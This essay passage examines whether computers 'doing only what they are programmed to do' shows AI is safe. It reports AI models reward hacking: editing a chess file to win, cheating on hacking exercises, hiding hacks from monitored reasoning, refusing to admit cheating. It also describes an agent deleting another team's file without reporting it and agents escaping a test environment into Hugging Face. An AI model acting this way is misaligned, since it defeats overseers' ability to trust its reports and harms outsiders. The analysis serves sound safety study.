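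Whether that criticism succeeds depends on what "explain" means. If a complete record of the code, the parameters and every multiplication counts as an explanation, every digital computer fails the test, so it can't distinguish between them. If a person has to be able to follow the explanation, today's language models pass too easily. Before Lindsey and colleagues traced how a model adds 36 and 59, its answer of 95 might have passed, though nobody would call that an original idea. On this reading the test measures how much the designers understand, so a machine could stop counting as original because someone built a better tool for studying it, even though the machine and its output stayed the same.

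The *Stanford Encyclopedia* entry suggests a much easier standard: producing new sentences that suit the circumstances, as people constantly do in ordinary conversation, is a kind of origination. Language models also do this constantly. The standard is reasonable but limited, because someone who doubts that machines can originate anything is usually thinking of something rarer than ordinary conversation.

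Riedl's version drops the condition about explanation. A human judge might ask for a story in which aliens abduct a boy, and the girl he loves saves the world with the help of a talking cat. The judge keeps adding requirements until the machine fails, and a referee rules out requests that an average person could not meet. This is a sensible way to measure ability, but it does not determine who should get credit for the story.

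### Two mathematical results of 2026

Lovelace's own remark about anticipating mathematical truths offers a more useful standard. In 2026 AI systems settled two well-known problems whose answers nobody knew.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A suitably scaled square grid gives a number of pairs that grows slightly faster than *n*, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). People posed the problem, developed the mathematics the model used, built the model and checked its answer. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* treats the disproof as an example of AI combining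 ideas from different areas of mathematics in a new way.

The second problem is the Jacobian conjecture, whose general form dates from 1939. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant describes how such a map stretches space near each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

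In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three dimensions he had found using the company's model Claude Fable 5. The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0), so no map can undo it. A reader can check part of this by hand. The last of the map's three formulas, 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*, gives 0 at all three points. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, though the two-dimensional case is still open.

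The counterexample is easy to check but was very hard to find. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao points out that for a map of this kind, some 1,300 coefficients of the determinant would ordinarily have to cancel, many more than the number of coefficients one can choose in the map. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed.

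A geometric explanation came only afterwards. Tao's version starts by multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any of them can be the linear polynomial while the other two form the quadratic, so three different inputs give the same output. Tao then restricts the inputs so that the map is reversible near every point, and picks out a slice of them that is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. He still has no completely satisfying geometric explanation for that equivalence.

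Some mathematicians were less impressed by an answer that came without an explanation. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* quotes Andrew Blumberg of Columbia University, who compared it to a tablet from Mount Sinai announcing that cancer can be cured. He also wanted to learn something from the answer. That is a good reason to value Tao's explanation, but Lovelace's sentence was about anticipating truths, and the counterexample is a truth. These results refute her remark if it is read as a claim about computers in general, though that reading goes beyond what she wrote.

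Her defenders have a stronger case on the question of credit. Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, who had spent a decade using algorithms on problems of this kind, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg that machines are "abysmal" at asking questions, and that mathematicians name great problems after the people who pose them. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki cautioned that the result did not come from a one-line prompt, according to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*. Alpöge had not published his prompts when the news broke. If he had suggested building the map out of products of polynomials, much of the discovery would be his. If he had only stated the conjecture and told the model to keep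 trying, his part in finding the map would be small.

Mathew's part is easier to judge, because mathematicians credit a doctoral student with a proof even when a supervisor supplied the problem. By the same standard, working on someone else's question does not disqualify a machine from credit. A defender of Lovelace can reply that credit is partly praise, and that it makes no sense to praise a machine, which Samuel said has no will. On that view, all the praise for the counterexample goes to Alpöge, Mathew and the people who built Fable, even if none of them had the idea for the map.

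## Does the objection give any reason to think AI is safe?

People who dismiss the danger of AI with the everyday objection usually don't care who gets the credit for a theorem. They want to show that AI is safe, and their argument has three steps:

1. An AI does only what people tell it to do.
2. What people tell it to do is what they want.
3. So an AI in good hands is safe.

The first two steps together imply that an AI does only what people want. Even that would not quite make it safe, because good people sometimes want things that turn out badly. The chemists who developed CFCs wanted a refrigerant that would not poison anyone. They succeeded, but CFCs damaged the ozone layer.

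Alexander rejects the second step. In his cancer story the machine obeys its instructions, but people have given it the wrong ones. According to the reply from learning, the first step is false if "what people tell it" means behaviour that somebody specified, since nobody wrote out most of what a trained model does. Either reply is enough to defeat the argument, because a machine can do the wrong thing by obeying the wrong instructions, or despite having the right ones if its behaviour comes from somewhere else.

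Refuting an argument for safety doesn't establish danger, though. A robot lawnmower that doesn't respond to its controls once a week isn't fully under its owner's control, but it doesn't threaten civilisation. To cause a disaster, an AI would have to depart from what people want in a seriously harmful way and be able to carry this through before anyone stopped it. That ability doesn't follow from computers following instructions literally, and Alexander argues for it in a separate part of the FAQ.

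### Source code and growth

Some of the people who warn most loudly about AI accept much of what the objector says about programs. Nate Soares gave a talk at Google while he was executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI with human goals. In that talk, *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, which the Future of Life Institute republished, Soares (2017) calls the idea of an AI "breaking free" of its source code "just confused". He says that the system is its source code, and that even a program that rewrites its own objectives does so by running the code people gave it, which is consistent with Samuel's argument against Wiener.

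Soares uses the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia* to argue that a machine can be dangerous while doing exactly what it was programmed to do. Suppose Mickey Mouse programs the broom to score 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't, and to choose actions with a high expected score. The score leaves out other things Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. It also gives the broom no reason to stop. If the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, its expected score is 0.999, and it can raise that slightly by fetching more water in case there is a leak. So it keeps fetching water and floods the workshop.

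Soares also gives the reply from learning in the same talk. Like Alexander, he contrasts people's goals with what evolution selected for. He expects a similar mismatch if developers use gradient descent to train a system whose workings they don't understand. The system's goal would closely match theirs in training but diverge sharply in some new situations.

Soares later wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's founder. They give the reply from learning near the front of the book, saying that AIs are "grown, not crafted". Engineers understand the process that adjusts the numbers, but not how the finished numbers produce the AI's behavior. This is compatible with the remark about source code if "source code" includes the stored numbers. But Soares also said in 2017 that the serious question was whether "the objectives we've specified are correct".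 That wording suits the broom much better than a language model, whose code has no line stating its aims.

The prediction in the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doesn't follow from AI being "grown, not crafted". People also grow wheat without specifying the result, and the result is usually acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares need further arguments that a superintelligence's aims would be incompatible with human survival and that people wouldn't get a second try.

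Soares also responds to the claim that AI would be safe in good hands. He imagines a box that can find an input that makes the output of any mathematical function extremely large. He says he would know how to cause a random catastrophe with it, but not how to do good. As he puts it, "Good intentions aren't sneezed into computer programs by kind-hearted programmers." This may be right as a warning about a superintelligence, but it has held up badly as a general statement about AI, since well-meaning people now get a great deal of useful work out of language models.

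### Asking a language model to cure cancer

When Alexander wrote the FAQ in 2016, he could say that no AI was able to pass a first-grade reading comprehension test. It was natural to imagine that the builders of a superintelligence would have to code "cure cancer" themselves, and would leave out most of what people take for granted.

Language models don't have this trouble with ordinary requests. Someone who asks a chatbot to help cure cancer gets an answer about drug targets or clinical trials, because the chatbot learned in training what people usually mean by such words. The commenter who said the FAQ's warnings assumed pure reinforcement learning, with no language learned first, was largely right about this.

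Alexander said that a superintelligence would understand what people meant, but that understanding alone would not make it comply. That is still true. But developers also reward their models for acting on what people meant, at least where the people judging the answers can tell whether the models did so. So the second step of the safety argument is stronger than it was in 2016, if "what people tell it" means the request a user types.

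Developers also tell a model what to do through the score they use in training. Training improves the score as the computer calculates it, whether or not it matches what they intended. Suppose they reward a model for writing code that passes ten tests. The model can write a program that solves the problem, or one that recognises the ten test inputs and prints the expected answers. Both programs get the full score, and the second may be easier to write.

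### Reward hacking

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the people who set the score did not want. In a well-known example from 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told language models to win at chess against Stockfish, a chess engine they could not beat. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model o3 tried to win by hacking in 88% of its runs, for instance by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces. It won no games fairly. The older o1-preview attempted hacks in 36% of 123 runs.

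Ward says that "nothing malfunctioned", because the models pursued the objective they had. This is the closest real case to the FAQ's literal-minded machine, but the experiment doesn't show why o3 cheated. It may have taken "win" literally, or its earlier training may have rewarded it so often for passing tests by any available means that it kept doing so, regardless of what it understood about fair play in chess.

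Some AI models cheat even when people explicitly forbid it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises, in which the aim is to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text called a flag. With no warning, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% honestly. In the other passes they cheated, for example by searching the internet for a published solution. Kouremetis then told them to solve the exercises legitimately, and in a harsher version listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed exercises by cheating under the harsher instructions, and a warning made four models cheat more often.

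These models followed their programs perfectly but disobeyed their instructions, so an AI does not do only what people tell it to do, in the plainest sense of those words. Alexander granted the objector too much on this point, but his prediction that a machine would look for ways round a rule added to its goal makes more sense for models like these than for a machine that obeys every word. As the warnings grew stricter, the remaining cheating moved from web searches towards probing the computers that ran the test. Still, the instructions removed about three quarters of the cheating, so telling a model what people want helps a good deal.

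AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using a computer, can learn to cheat from each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When Vaid told them that the system would accept any work that passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat without being told to, even when it was labeled "rejected".

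### Pressure on the wrong thing

A small training run at Google showed what can happen when training puts pressure on a model's written reasoning, the notes it makes while working towards an answer. The run did not contribute to any model Google released.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring process, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which is decent evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention fewer of them.

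If the 26% fairly measures how much the hacking grew, then there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. The fall in suspicious words looked like a large improvement, but most of it came from a change in how the model wrote.

In effect, the training discouraged talk of cheating rather than cheating itself, so the model talked about it less. The FAQ's point about the second step therefore applies even without a superintelligence or a literal reading of English. Less talk of cheating also makes models harder to supervise, because people read their written reasoning to find out what they are doing. Asking the model afterwards may not help either. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute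 caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most of them would not admit it.

### How often agents cheat

Some developers have got much better at preventing this. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Google's newer Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 18.6% and 8.0% of runs.

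The range from 0.8% to 62.8% is evidence against the view that training inevitably produces a high rate of cheating. It is also evidence against the safety argument. All 20 models follow their programs equally well, so following a program can't explain why their rates differ.

Gray Swan's count includes more than tampering with a score. In one case Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it. People deal with accidents like that every week, but the worry is that such a model "points to larger problems in settings where the stakes are higher", a phrase quoted in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026).

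Some evidence supports that worry. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks in training went on to misbehave in unrelated ways, including sabotage. They could largely prevent this, for example by telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, so that it did not learn cheating as part of a generally bad character. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK's AI Security Institute repeated the work with openly available models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Their models cheated reliably, but the wider misbehaviour appeared only in some models and some runs. A high cheating rate is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely, but it does not prove what the model would do with more power.

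Cheating by AI has already harmed outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their controlled environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) cites the break-in as a prominent example of reward hacking.

### When the score is right

A system can learn the wrong aim even when its score correctly measures what its designers want. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns an aim that fits the training cases but differs from the intended one in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) describes an agent trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, as they intended, but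 in training the coin was always at the far right of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before.

Here the first step of the safety argument fails, although the second holds. The researchers rewarded what they wanted, but the agent learned a different aim that earned exactly as much reward in the training levels, so nothing in those levels could have distinguished the two aims.

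The game is tiny, and the problem was easy to fix once somebody knew about it. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed the coin less often if they moved the coin around in some of the training levels. Developers can likewise train for any difference between training and use that they anticipate. It is harder to be confident about a superintelligence, because developers can't safely include in training the situation that matters most, in which it could overpower them.

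### People choose the objectives

A sceptic can point out that people were responsible for every case so far. Palisade Research gave o3 access to the file with the chess position, Google's engineers set up the training run, and OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Ward, who takes these incidents seriously, observes that a person could switch off each of the safeguards that failed. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue more generally in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control. They reject the picture of AI as an agent that determines its own future.

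The objection is right about responsibility. If a company's agent breaks into someone else's computers, the company can't excuse itself by saying that nobody specified the break-in, since it chose to train the agent and put it to work. "Computers only do what they're programmed to do" is a good answer to a company that blames its model. But it only establishes who should pay for any damage, and gives no reason to think the damage won't happen.

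Misuse also comes from people, as the objector concedes by specifying good hands. Obedience makes this problem worse. Alexander notes near the end of section 5 that a superintelligence that did exactly what Google's chief executive wanted would give one person a lot of power, and that this person might tell it to take over the world. Soares thought in 2017 that such worries would become relevant only once people could make AI reliable. That seems wrong, because a criminal can make do with a system that obeys most of the time. Gray Swan also found that a single attempt to get around GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards succeeds in getting help with biological weapons 2.9% of the time. If repeated attempts were independent, 24 of them would give an attacker about an even chance of success, although getting an answer is a long way from having a weapon.

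### Would testing catch a dangerous system?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue against stories like the cancer one. They say a system will have to prove reliable in less important decisions before anyone lets it make important ones. A robot that fetches paperclips as fast as possible by ignoring traffic laws or stealing the paperclips will fail at that stage, and its makers will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with important decisions.

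In section 5.2 of the FAQ, Alexander gave two reasons why testing an AI might not work. An AI as clever as a human has no better way to cure cancer than medical research, so it would pass the test no matter what it might do with more power. An AI that expected to become more powerful could also behave well on purpose until then.

The first reason is better supported, since CoinRun shows that an agent can do perfectly well until its situation changes. The second requires a machine that plans far ahead and hides the plan. The silent hacking by Google's model falls well short of that, because training can make a model stop mentioning its shortcuts even if it has no long-term plan. But Narayanan and Kapoor rely on companies to hold back systems that fail in small matters, yet Google released one that cheats in more than half of Gray Swan's runs.
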